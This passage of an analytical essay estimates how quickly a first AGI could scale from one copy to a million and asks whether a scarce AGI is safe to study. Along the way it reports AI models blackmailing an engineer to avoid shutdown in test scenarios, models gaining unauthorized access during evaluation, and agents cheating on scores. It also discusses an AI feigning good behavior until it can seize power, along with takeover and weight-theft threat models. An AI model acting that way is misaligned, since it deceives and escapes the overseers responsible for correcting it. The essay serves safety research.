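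Costs might fall faster at first. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest range of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold. Developers may reach a new level of ability inefficiently, then find the easiest savings first. A first AGI would be at a new level, so its cost might drop steeply for a year or two and then more slowly.

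### Why a first AGI might take longer to become cheap

The lags measure how long rivals take to copy a success. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes a cycle that has repeated with each major advance in language models. One lab finds a better method and takes the lead, then others work out what it did and catch up. Many of those rivals were already training similar models and lacked only one or two ideas.

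They could also use the product they were copying. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of training on Claude's outputs, according to Epoch AI. If the owners of an AGI kept it to themselves, rivals would have no outputs to train on and might not know it existed. Each lag also counts from the leading model's release, which may be months after the model first worked.

The cost of running the first AGI might also have to fall further than GPT-4's did. GPT-4 was already cheap enough for OpenAI to sell to the public when developers began to match it with smaller models. An AGI that needed a whole supercomputer would have to become many thousands of times cheaper to reach that point. A smaller model would then have to match the AGI across most kinds of intellectual work, which is much harder to do, or even to check, than matching a test score.

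The owners of an AGI, however, would have its weights and training data, and probably more computing power than their rivals. OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini on the same day. On Epoch AI's index of ability, the mini model scored just below o3, which had been among OpenAI's best models four months earlier. A developer could therefore have a cheap version ready at launch if it could accept a somewhat weaker system. The lags may overstate how long the owners of a first AGI would take to get it running on less hardware, and understate how long it would be before everyone could run it.

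### Could a gaming PC run an AGI?

All this evidence comes from language models. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, expects AGI to come from a different, more brain-like method. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that a January 2023 gaming PC with one RTX 4090 could run, at human speed, an AGI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann.

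The argument treats the brain's computation as an upper limit on what an AGI would need. Byrnes estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses, each passing on a signal once every one to ten seconds. If each signal counts as one operation, the brain does 10 to 100 trillion operations a second. He thinks a sensible program might need a hundred times fewer operations, since it wouldn't have to simulate neurons, though he admits he doesn't justify that number. The RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, can do about 83 trillion operations a second.

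For memory, Byrnes compared the brain with GPT-3, an older language model that contains far more facts than any person knows, and concluded that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information. After a reader reminded him of people who have memorized thousands of books, he raised this to 100 gigabytes but kept his probabilities. The change seems more important than he allows, because the RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes. If an AGI needed all 100, most of the data would have to be kept in the PC's main memory, which the card can reach only over the slow connection. Byrnes replies that a person uses only a small part of what they know at any moment.

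Byrnes's estimate is for three years after it becomes widely known how to build such an AGI, so it allows time for people to make the software more efficient. But he also doubts that the first AGI would need one of the world's largest computers. Many more people experiment on small machines than on huge ones, and a startup or university group that found a much better method might develop it on whatever computers they had.

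His upper limit of 100 trillion operations a second can be applied to the original thought experiment. If an AGI needs that much computing to run at human speed, Jaguar, the fastest supercomputer of 2009, could have run about 17 of them, and ASCI Red, the fastest in 1999, could have run one at a fortieth of human speed. An AGI as scarce as the commenter imagined would have been plausible in 1999, but it would have been very slow.

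Critics of the estimate think it overlooks memory limits. One commenter on Byrnes's post argued that a graphics card would have to fetch about a byte from memory for every synaptic signal, or 100 trillion bytes a second, which would take about 100 RTX 4090s. Another counted one byte for each of 68 trillion synapses. About 17 H100s could do the arithmetic, but holding the data would take roughly 850. Byrnes replied to this kind of objection that the brain has far more synapses than information to store. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the median forecast at the time was equivalent to about 3,600 RTX 4090s five years after the first AGI.

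These estimates range from one chip to a few thousand. The difference matters a lot for running an AGI at home, but even at 1,000 H100s per copy, the chips running at the end of 2025 could have supported about 12,000 to 16,000 copies. Nobody in the exchange expected a brain-like AGI to need a whole supercomputer of today's size.

Byrnes's main doubt about his estimate is that researchers might miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with enormous amounts of computation. Their AGI would then need expensive hardware until somebody found the principle, and nobody can say how long that would take. Byrnes quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity could eventually get an AGI to run on a home computer from 1995, but thought that getting close to that might take a hundred or a thousand years.

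## How long is the delay in total, and could the AGI shorten it?

Suppose that only one copy of a first AGI can run on the day training ends, and that its owners want a million. They can take over machines that other people are using, wait for new machines, and find ways to run each copy on less hardware. These gains multiply. If a takeover multiplies the owners' hardware by *k*, the hardware then grows by a factor of *g* each year, and better software cuts the hardware per copy by a factor of *s* each year, an AGI that starts with *n* copies has

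*n* × *k* × (*g* × *s*)^*t*

copies after *t* years. The scale-up delay is the value of *t* at which this reaches a million.

### From one copy to a million

If the owners rely on new machines alone, the delay depends on which of Epoch AI's growth rates applies. Total computing capacity has grown about 2.6-fold a year, and at that rate it takes a little over 14 years to go from one copy to a million. The capacity to run AI agents has grown 4.6-fold a year, which would shorten the delay to about 9 years. If total capacity grows 2.6-fold a year and software also improves threefold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, the number of copies grows 7.8-fold a year and the delay is about 7 years.

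The table gives the delay in years, including for AGIs that start with more copies. The figures in brackets are the delays if the owners first multiply their hardware by eight, which is roughly what OpenAI would have gained at the end of 2025 by taking over every running AI chip in the world.

| Copies on the first day | Capacity grows 2.6× a year | Capacity grows 4.6× a year | Capacity grows 2.6× and software improves 3× |
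|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5 (12.3) | 9.1 (7.7) | 6.7 (5.7) |
| 100 | 9.6 (7.5) | 6.0 (4.7) | 4.5 (3.5) |
| 10,000 | 4.8 (2.6) | 3.0 (1.7) | 2.2 (1.2) |
| 1 million | none | none | none |

A takeover saves the time ordinary growth would need to produce the same eightfold increase, which is one year at the fastest growth rate and 2.2 years at the slowest. Owners who start with fewer chips save more time. If one copy fills a data center with 470,000 H100-equivalents and the owners have no other data center, taking over the world's chips gives them 34 copies and saves between 1.7 and 3.7 years.

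The number of copies on the first day matters most. Starting with 100 times as many shortens the wait by 4.8 years at the slowest rate and by 2.2 years at the fastest. If a million copies fit on the training cluster, there is no delay. Roughly that many would fit for a model trained on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days.

Software also affects whether the owners could pay for a million copies. At 470,000 H100-equivalents each, the hardware would cost $23,500 trillion at present prices. With a complete takeover and threefold software gains, the wait would be about five years, and by then each copy would need about 250 times less hardware. The total cost would still be just under $100 trillion, about a year of the world's output. Nobody could spend that much on chips, so an AGI this scarce would stay scarce for longer than the formula implies, unless its software improved much faster.

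### Gains that are easy to count twice

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying that by the 2.6-fold growth in capacity would bring the longest delay below four years, but it would count some hardware improvements twice, because both trends are partly due to cheaper chips. The threefold software gain is safer to use because Gundlach and colleagues had already divided out the improvement in hardware prices.

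Combining the threefold gain with the 4.6-fold growth gives a delay of 5.3 years, but it is less clear whether the two should be combined. The 4.6-fold figure includes better memory and faster connections between chips. If the adjustment for hardware prices missed some of those improvements, the threefold gain includes them too, and combining the figures counts them twice.

Takeovers cause a similar problem. A lab that quadruples its capacity every year, while the world's capacity grows 2.6-fold, is already taking machines that would otherwise have gone to others. At that rate, it would gain the eightfold increase from a takeover in about five years, so a formula that includes both its fourfold growth and a separate takeover counts some of the same machines twice. If the delay is longer than five years, gradual growth reaches a million copies on the same date as an immediate takeover, with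 fewer copies in the meantime.

Some software gains don't belong in the formula. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that the improvements developers make after a model's main training, such as better prompting and tool use, are worth a factor of three a year. These improvements make a model more capable, but many do so by using more computation on each answer, so fewer copies can run.

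### Could the AGI find the savings itself?

All these growth rates come from years when nobody had an AGI to work on the problem. An AGI could change the software rate soonest, because a better program can run on existing chips as soon as engineers install it. If AI doubled the pace of software progress, the delay would fall from the 6.7 years in the table to 4.4 years. At four times the pace it would be 2.6 years, and at ten times it would be 1.2 years. The last case requires software to cut the hardware needed per copy more than 300,000-fold, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

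Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think scarcity could end this way. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI that needs a significant fraction of the world's computing power. It might be smart enough to discover algorithms and chip designs that soon lead to a thousand smarter-than-human AIs, each thinking thousands of times faster than people. A thousand copies at a thousand times human speed do as much work as a million at human speed, so the increase would be at least as large as the one in the table.

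Their evidence that such a large saving is possible comes from the human body, which runs on about 100 watts. A one-gigawatt data center uses as much power as ten million people. If a single AGI needed all of that power, it could in principle be made far more efficient. But the comparison doesn't show how long the improvement would take, or how much of it ordinary chips could achieve. Byrnes's worry about the brain also applies here, since researchers might take a long time to discover some principle that makes the brain efficient.

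An AGI can also help least when few copies of it are running. If it is about as able as a skilled person, one copy adds one tireless researcher to a large field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how the company's researchers use AI, estimates that by mid-August the company's research organization was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labor. One more agent, even a very good one, would hardly be noticeable in such an organization.

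There are two ways around this. The AGI might be much better than any human researcher at finding efficient algorithms, in which case a single copy could matter a lot. Or the cheaper AI systems that already exist might do the work, an option the AGI of 1999 would not have had. Today's agents are not AGIs, but there are a great many of them, and they could speed up the search for savings before and after the AGI arrives.

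### Turning long thinking into quick answers

Ord describes a more specific route, modeled on AlphaGo Zero, whose network learned to reproduce the results of its searches. Each round of search and training used 25,000 games.

After 36 hours, the program was better than the version that had trained for months and beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Within 72 hours, it could beat that version by 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 4.9 million games, or about 1,960 rounds, when the network could no longer learn much from its own searches.

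Developers could try the same thing with a language model by letting it reason at length, training a new model to give the final answers without the reasoning, and repeating. Ord is mainly interested in how capable the models might become, but even one round could increase the number of copies. Suppose an AGI reached human level by using a hundred times as much computation on each answer as it would take to answer directly, and developers could run 10,000 copies. If a new model gave equally good answers directly, they could run a million copies on the same chips.

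The owners would need the AGI's own output to train the new model. Four billion tokens were enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, though a system as broadly capable as an AGI may need far more. At 10 tokens a second each, 10,000 copies would write 4 billion tokens in about 11 hours, while a single copy would take almost 13 years. An AGI that starts with thousands of copies could therefore become much more common within weeks or months, but a single copy would struggle to produce enough training data to begin.

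Ord is not sure that the process would work for language models. It might level off quickly or take years of engineering. Each round might need a much larger model, which would cancel out the saving. The process could also work only in fields like mathematics and programming, in which case the AGI would still be expensive to run for other work.

### Experiments, factories and harder ideas

Researchers usually have to train and test models to find out whether an idea for saving hardware works. If the AGI occupies the only machine that can run it, its owners have to stop it whenever they want to test one of its ideas at full size. They can test on smaller machines, but methods that work on a small model sometimes fail on a large one. OpenAI expects computing power to limit research more as AI removes other bottlenecks.

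New chip designs take longer to yield gains than new software, but AI already helps with chip design. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, reports that OpenAI's models improved a forthcoming AMD chip by 14% on a measure that combines power, performance and area. The work reportedly completed a year of chip development in less than five months.

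Saving seven months of design time is useful, but a 14% gain equals less than two months of growth at 2.6-fold a year. Once the design is finished, making and installing the chips still takes about eight months, even at the front of the queue. An AGI could achieve a gain larger than 14%, and perhaps improve some of the manufacturing steps, but it would have to wait for each generation of chips before running on them.

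Ideas may also get harder to find. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, but they had to put far more money and labor into research because its productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't change this, because the problems themselves get harder.

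Thorstad concedes that the fishing-out argument may matter little for research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. It becomes serious when progress must span many orders of magnitude. On fixed hardware, going from 10,000 copies to a million requires a hundredfold efficiency gain, which developers have achieved before. Going from one copy to a million requires a gain of six orders of magnitude, so the argument is much stronger there.

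### Would the AGI need more chip factories first?

The AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Alex Mallen asked a closely related question, which is whether developers will have an AI that could plausibly take over the world before they have used AI to raise chip production more than tenfold above its trend. They call an AI capable of takeover if it would have more than a 25% chance of succeeding, with human allies if necessary, in a world where nobody else had powerful AI. Under this definition, an AI that could succeed only with a great many copies doesn't qualify if there isn't enough hardware to run them.

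Their post gives a 75% chance that developers could reach this point without the extra chips, provided that AI surpasses the top human experts before 2040. It gives a 60% chance that this would happen in practice. Developers might get there through a feedback loop in software research, a single large advance in algorithms, or by buying chips that factories already know how to make.

If new chip factories had to be built first, the delay would last years. In that time, everybody would see that AI was transforming the economy, and companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, would gain influence over what happened next.

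One commenter thought the estimates were too high. AI has improved because developers increased hardware, spending and algorithmic research together, and hardware production has always been the slower part. Past trends already reflect that, so the commenter saw no reason for algorithms to start improving much faster than hardware when AI becomes dangerous.

Greenblatt answered with a rough calculation of whether AI research could speed itself up on a fixed stock of chips. The first version narrowly supported acceleration, but Greenblatt later accepted that the method was wrong. A corrected version, using the same inputs, follows.

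Greenblatt estimated that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, while the hardware for research grows fourfold and the effective labor of researchers 1.6-fold. Greenblatt also guessed that researchers with a tenth of the computing power would work about 2.5 times more slowly. This gives hardware a weight of 0.4 and labor a weight of 0.6, so total research input grows by

4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6 ≈ 2.3

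times a year. If a 2.3-fold increase in input produces a 3.5-fold improvement, each doubling of input produces about 1.5 doublings of efficiency.

If the number of chips is fixed, only labor can grow. Doubling labor raises total input by a factor of 2^0.6, or about 1.5, which produces 0.9 doublings of efficiency. Each doubling of AI labor therefore leads to slightly less than another doubling, and progress gradually slows.

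But the result is very sensitive to the inputs. If algorithms improve fourfold a year, the 0.9 becomes 0.99. Greenblatt also thought that doubling algorithmic efficiency might be worth slightly more than doubling the labor, because better algorithms make AIs more capable as well as cheaper to run. With that adjustment, the figure reaches 1.09, and progress accelerates. Because the inputs are partly guesses, the calculation can't show whether progress would actually accelerate.

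Greenblatt estimated a roughly 50% chance of a runaway, meaning a gain of more than 500-fold above the existing trend. A 500-fold gain used entirely to run more copies would turn 2,000 copies into a million, but one copy into only 500. To reach a million copies, the owners of a lone AGI would still need new hardware or a much larger gain.

### A reproduction number for AI research

Burtsev analyzes the same feedback with a quantity like the reproduction number of an infectious disease:

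*R* = *χa* / *σ*.

Here *a* is how strongly a better AI raises the productivity of later AI research, *χ* is the share of that benefit that remains after testing, training and deployment, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small improvement in AI leads to larger ones in later rounds if *R* is above 1, while the effect of each improvement fades if *R* is below 1, though progress can still be fast.

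In the model, adding researchers or chips speeds up progress without changing *R*, because it brings both the benefits and the harder problems sooner. *R* can also fall again, because *σ* rises as the easy improvements within one approach run out. The acceleration then ends until somebody finds a new approach.

The results depend heavily on the strength of the feedback. In Burtsev's simulation, going from AGI to superintelligence takes 72 years with no feedback, about 12 years when *a* is 3, less than three years when *a* is 6, and under six months when *a* is 15. All the cases with feedback assume that an improvement takes half a year to affect later research. Nobody has measured *a*, and Burtsev chose these values to illustrate different kinds of behavior.

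The model represents hardware as physical headroom, the ratio of available to required capacity. In the 12-year case, a headroom of 8 causes no delay, but Burtsev's assumptions imply that a headroom of 2 delays superintelligence by about four years if the software keeps to its own schedule. A headroom of 0.75 delays the AGI by about a year and superintelligence by nearly eight years.

Hardware matters more when the software improves faster. If the software for superintelligence takes less than six months to develop, hardware capacity grows by only about 12% in that time. Even a headroom of 8 is then far too small, and enough hardware becomes available only about ten years after the AGI. If capacity grew 2.6-fold a year instead of at Burtsev's much slower rate, the wait would still be more than two and a half years.

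So a rapid increase in ability would not by itself end the scarcity. The AGI would have to reduce the hardware needed for a given level of ability, as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Burtsev's example keeps that amount of hardware fixed, so it may overstate how firm a limit hardware is.

### How much AI research can AI do now?

The most detailed published figures on how well AI agents do research tasks come from OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which measured agents on tasks that OpenAI's staff hand to them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

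Improving inference code, which serves a model to its users, is one of the main ways to fit more copies on the same chips. Agents were therefore weak at one of the jobs that would matter most for shortening the delay. That weakness may not last, since OpenAI's September report found that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July on tasks of several lengths.

Even if a 46% success rate meant that AI could do 46% of all research work instantly, research would go at most 1.85 times faster, because people would still do the rest at their old pace. This follows from Thorstad's general rule for bottlenecks, by which a process can become at most ten times faster if nine-tenths of it can be sped up and the rest can't. In the earlier example, a 1.85-fold speedup would shorten the 6.7-year delay to about 4.6 years. The real effect could be smaller, because agents do worse on some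 longer tasks and people have to check their work.

According to OpenAI's September report, agents had needed at least one human intervention in over half of the tasks they completed successfully in the previous six months that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal part of what agents produced. OpenAI nevertheless says it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it succeeds, AI could take over much of the efficiency research before any system matches skilled people at most other intellectual work.

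### How likely is a very fast speed-up?

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project. Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that, within the next three years, AI research will make something like ten years of progress in six months on a roughly fixed stock of chips and data. He thinks the evidence is too weak for a higher number. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027.

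Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, holds a view closer to Kokotajlo's. In another interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he says that on the current trajectory there is a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

Ten years of software progress at threefold a year would cut the hardware needed per copy about 59,000-fold. Combined with an eightfold gain from taking over existing machines, this could turn a single copy into almost half a million in six months without any new chips. If the runaway that Erdil describes happened and mainly reduced the hardware needed per copy, the delay would be months even for an AGI that started with as few copies as the one in the 2022 thought experiment. Erdil thinks this is unlikely in the near future, but a 10–20% chance is too high for anyone to plan on a delay of years.

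Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. But a late AGI doesn't imply a long scale-up delay, because hardware accumulates in the meantime, as Shulman and Sandberg argued. If the world's AI computing capacity grew by only 50% a year until 2040, it would be almost 300 times as large as now. An AGI that needed 470,000 H100-equivalents per copy could then start with about 10,000 copies if its owners could use all of that capacity. There would be fewer copies only if AGI had arrived late because each copy needed far more hardware.

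## Is one scarce AGI safe to experiment with, and what could be learned in time?

Even a scale-up delay of many years would do little to make experiments safer if a single copy were already dangerous, or if nothing learned from studying it held for a million copies. Whether either is true depends on what an AGI could do alone and on how AI safety research works, so counting chips can't settle it.

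### How much harm could one copy do?

One copy can't do very much work. If it is about as able as a skilled person but works ten times as fast, day and night, it does roughly the work of 40 people. Many groups of 40 clever people mean harm, and the world usually copes with them, though not always. The copy's owners also know where it is and can cut its power.

In the simple hazard model from earlier, the chance of catastrophe depends heavily on how safe the lone copy is. Suppose again that many copies carry a hazard of 10% a month, that research reduces the danger at Gan's fitted rate, and that these copies arrive after five years. If the lone AGI carries a hazard of 0.1% a month, the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is 2%. At 1% a month the chance is about 12%, and at 5% a month it is 44%. Waiting longer than five years hardly lowers the last two figures, because nearly all the danger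 comes from the lone copy.

A lone AGI might still be more dangerous than 40 clever people. A system that matches skilled people at most work will probably be much better than them at some of it, and scarce hardware does little to limit how well it can solve a single problem.

In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that intelligence probably has thresholds where a small gain in ability makes a huge difference to what an AI can do. Their example is the transition from chimpanzees to humans, which was quick by the standards of evolution, though it looks gradual to us. The change from pre-industrial to industrial civilization was quicker still, and other animals didn't have time to adapt meaningfully to either. If AI has thresholds like these, people might be able to manage a million systems just below one of them but not a single system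 just above it.

The comparison is less convincing for a single copy. A lone human in a forest is not much of a threat to a troop of chimpanzees. Humans took over the planet in large numbers and over thousands of generations, by passing on what they had learned, so numbers seem to have mattered as well as intelligence. But an AGI's training data would already include much of what humanity has written. We also can't tell from the analogy where the next threshold is, or whether there is one anywhere near human ability.

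Even a copy with modest abilities could have a large effect through the people who use it. Its owners pay for it because they want its answers, and those answers can spread much further than the AGI itself. If it writes a program that a company installs on a million computers, any flaw in the program ends up on all of them. *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to extinction risk, similarly argues that people could keep a superintelligence harmless by burying it deep underground with no network connections or human contact, but that it would then be useless, and people build AI because they want it to change the world. A few scientists could avoid most of this danger by using a lone AGI purely for experiments, though its owners might not be content with that.

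Cutting the power also leaves the weights intact, and a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer the 500 gigabytes of a trillion-parameter model in a little over an hour. A thief would at first have no machine big enough to run the model, but could keep the file and wait. Someone with a hundredth of the necessary hardware, whose capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, could run it in just under five years. Most efficiency gains come from newly trained models, so they wouldn't greatly reduce the hardware needed to run the stolen one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends limiting how many people can access a model's weights on their own.

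All this assumes that the owners run their experiments competently. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents, which the company reported in July 2026, in which Claude models under evaluation gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Having only one copy to watch would make such mistakes less likely, but people would also have the least experience during the first tests of an AGI.

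### Would tests on a powerless AGI predict what a powerful one does?

Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. MIRI argues that many of the problems in aligning a superintelligence don't arise in weaker systems, which are safe simply because they can't do much harm. Developers would therefore have to solve those problems on the "first critical try", when a failure could be fatal, without having practiced on anything similar.

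MIRI compares testing an AI that has no real chance of taking over to watching how someone uses power in a board game, which wouldn't reveal whether they would abuse a great deal of real power. Having a real chance of taking over puts an AI in a different situation, so good behavior without that chance is weak evidence of how it would behave with it.

In the 2022 argument, the lone AGI is safe to study because it has little power. But if more power would change its behavior, people learn less from studying it while it has little.

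The conflict is less severe for copies than for successors, because copies have weights that people have already tested, and mainly their opportunities change. Researchers can also examine those weights directly instead of relying only on behavior, although MIRI thinks nobody yet understands what goes on inside these models well enough for that to be reassuring.

The usual reply to MIRI is that power and ability will grow step by step, so people will get many smaller tries before the critical one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general ability won't make large jumps as long as computing power and research effort increase fairly gradually. Developers can then test their safety methods at each level and find mistaken assumptions as they go. Those methods only need to work for the systems that might plausibly come next, rather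 than for an AI of any ability.

This reply leaves open how long each step takes. If AI research sped up enormously, AI could improve through many small steps in a few months. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* accepts that people would then have very little time to notice and react to problems, and suggests that AI may have to do more of the safety work itself.

The same idea applies to the number of copies. Going from one copy to a million takes six tenfold steps. If the number grows 7.8-fold a year, through more hardware and better software combined, each step lasts more than 13 months. If the whole scale-up takes six months, each step lasts one month. If a million copies can run on the first day, there are no steps unless the owners create them by holding copies back.

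More steps are useful only if problems show up at the early ones. A careless or impatient AGI might misbehave while there were only a hundred copies, and people could still stop it and learn from what happened. An AGI that wanted power and understood its situation would have a reason to behave well until it had a realistic chance of gaining it. MIRI thinks even fairly unintelligent people can manage that. But it also says the first AIs to try deceiving their evaluators are relatively bad at it, which suggests researchers may get some warning if they take early, clumsy attempts seriously.

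Many people more optimistic than MIRI also expect current methods to stop working at some point. According to *Returning to ARC*, this would happen when people could no longer recognize malicious behavior even if somebody pointed it out. Nobody knows when that will be, and different methods may well fail together. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub (2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones.

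### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

Nobody can yet check whether findings from a scarce AGI would hold for a million copies, but researchers have tested how well alignment training carries over from one situation to another in current models, with mixed results.

Anthropic had found that its Claude models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Teaching Claude Why*. Across three tests with such scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

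The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. About 10,000 examples lowered the rate only to 15%. The rate fell to 3% when the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text.

Training on a very different set of examples worked equally well with only 1/28 as much text. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice, so the assistant itself never faced the kind of situation used in the tests. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior, which suggests that it had learned something more general than how to pass the tests.

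Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in the tests, and its blackmail rate dropped to nearly zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. Anyone who had looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved. The owners of a scarce AGI could make the same mistake if they fixed every failure they found in the laboratory and took the clean results as proof that it was safe elsewhere.

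Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail, and the benefits lasted through later training. However, most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and the researchers have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale.

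A similar experiment at OpenAI was less successful. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. Researchers trained one on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose to behave well, another on the same number about AIs that chose to behave badly, and the third on neither set. All three then got the same reasoning training and no safety training.

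On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the versions scored in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the two versions trained on documents about AIs scored about the same on most tests, and the one whose documents described bad behavior did better on one. When the models worked as agents, the average scores of all three were statistically indistinguishable. The effect of the documents faded as the tests became less like them.

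The Anthropic and OpenAI experiments used different models, documents and later training, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they do make it hard to predict what a given kind of training will achieve. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand.

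In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) of Anthropic writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey adds that problems may become harder to catch by reading what models write, because more of their thinking happens without appearing in the text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A method that works for studying one AGI might therefore work less well on the next, and Lindsey's team wants to inspect models' internal activity directly.

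### How much testing can one copy do?

Researchers can test current models on millions of tasks, but a single copy of an AGI would get through far fewer. Suppose it does 100 tasks a day for two years, or 73,000 tasks, and never does anything dangerous. By a standard rule of thumb in statistics, if *n* trials produce no failures, researchers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, which here is about one in 24,000.

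A million copies working at the same pace would do 100 million tasks a day, and the two years of perfect behavior would be compatible with about 4,000 dangerous failures among them. Researchers can do better by looking for the situations in which failures are most likely instead of picking tasks at random. But they would have to guess what those situations were, and many might not arise until the AGI was in wide use.

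The other limit on learning is how quickly researchers can find and test remedies. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner showed in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that AI can make this very fast for some problems. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten alignment failures in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (caving in to what a user believes) and making up facts.

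For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and saw its scores on three to five tests. It then tried again. A separate program scored the results, rejected any method that made the model noticeably less capable, and kept one test hidden from the agents.

The agents' leading method improved the score on the hidden test for all ten failures. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used to develop them. When agents tried to improve the score on a single test, the gains didn't carry over, which fits what happened to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

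Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, in less than nine hours on average. For deception, they closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers, according to Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The comparison favors the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

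These results make a delay of a few months look more useful than it would have in 2022. Six months is long enough for about 90 two-day runs, one after another. But the agents worked fast because the models were small. If each attempt took a day on the only machine that could run the AGI, 150 attempts would take five months, and ten failures, at 150 attempts each, would take about four years. Researchers could develop remedies on smaller models and try only the best ones on the AGI. The remedies would then have to carry over much further than Chen and colleagues have shown, since a trillion-parameter model is more than 140 times the size of the largest one in their main experiments.

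### Can researchers tell whether the results are right?

Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems where a test can show whether a remedy works, but much of alignment research lacks such a test. Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, distinguishes empirical research, which resembles ordinary science, from conceptual research, which people can judge mainly by thinking about it. Experts already disagree about which existing work is good.

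Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about getting AI to do empirical research, and expects it to help people evaluate conceptual research. But he lists not having enough time as an extremely serious way to fail, even for people who have AI researchers as good as the best humans.

The owners of a scarce AGI would eventually have to combine all their findings into one judgment about whether it was safe to run many copies. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that if AI agents do the research, this judgment could be catastrophically wrong even when none of the agents is trying to sabotage it. A post with the same title explains that the agents' findings are likely to share errors, as the answers of identical copies do. A hundred studies that all point to safety might therefore all contain the same mistake.

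People may also struggle to keep up with what the agents have done. In three case studies at Arcadia Impact, a research organization, each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes, full of jargon. *automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that researchers who read the records often formed a biased or incorrect impression. The agents sometimes cheated blatantly when the researchers told them to raise a score, and it was hard to predict when they would. In this kind of work, producing results faster may not shorten the time people need to understand them.

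### What if some of the research can't be hurried?

Soares has used a simple model to explain why more researchers may not make up for less time. Suppose aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Researchers can divide 900 of these into five-year projects, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 person-years consist of four problems that take 25 years each, however many people are available.

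All four problems can be under way at once, so the minimum is 25 years. If nobody has started when the AGI arrives, the delays that the 2022 commenter had in mind lead to very different results:

| Scale-up delay | Five-year projects, with 180 people | The four 25-year problems |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | none finished | 2% of the way |
| 5 years | all finished | 20% of the way |
| 30 years | all finished | finished, with 5 years to spare |

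After five years, researchers have done 92% of the work but still can't align the AGI. The numbers are only illustrative, and Soares says the real situation is more complicated. In the model, work can also begin before the AGI exists. If researchers had already put 20 years into the four problems, a five-year delay would be enough.

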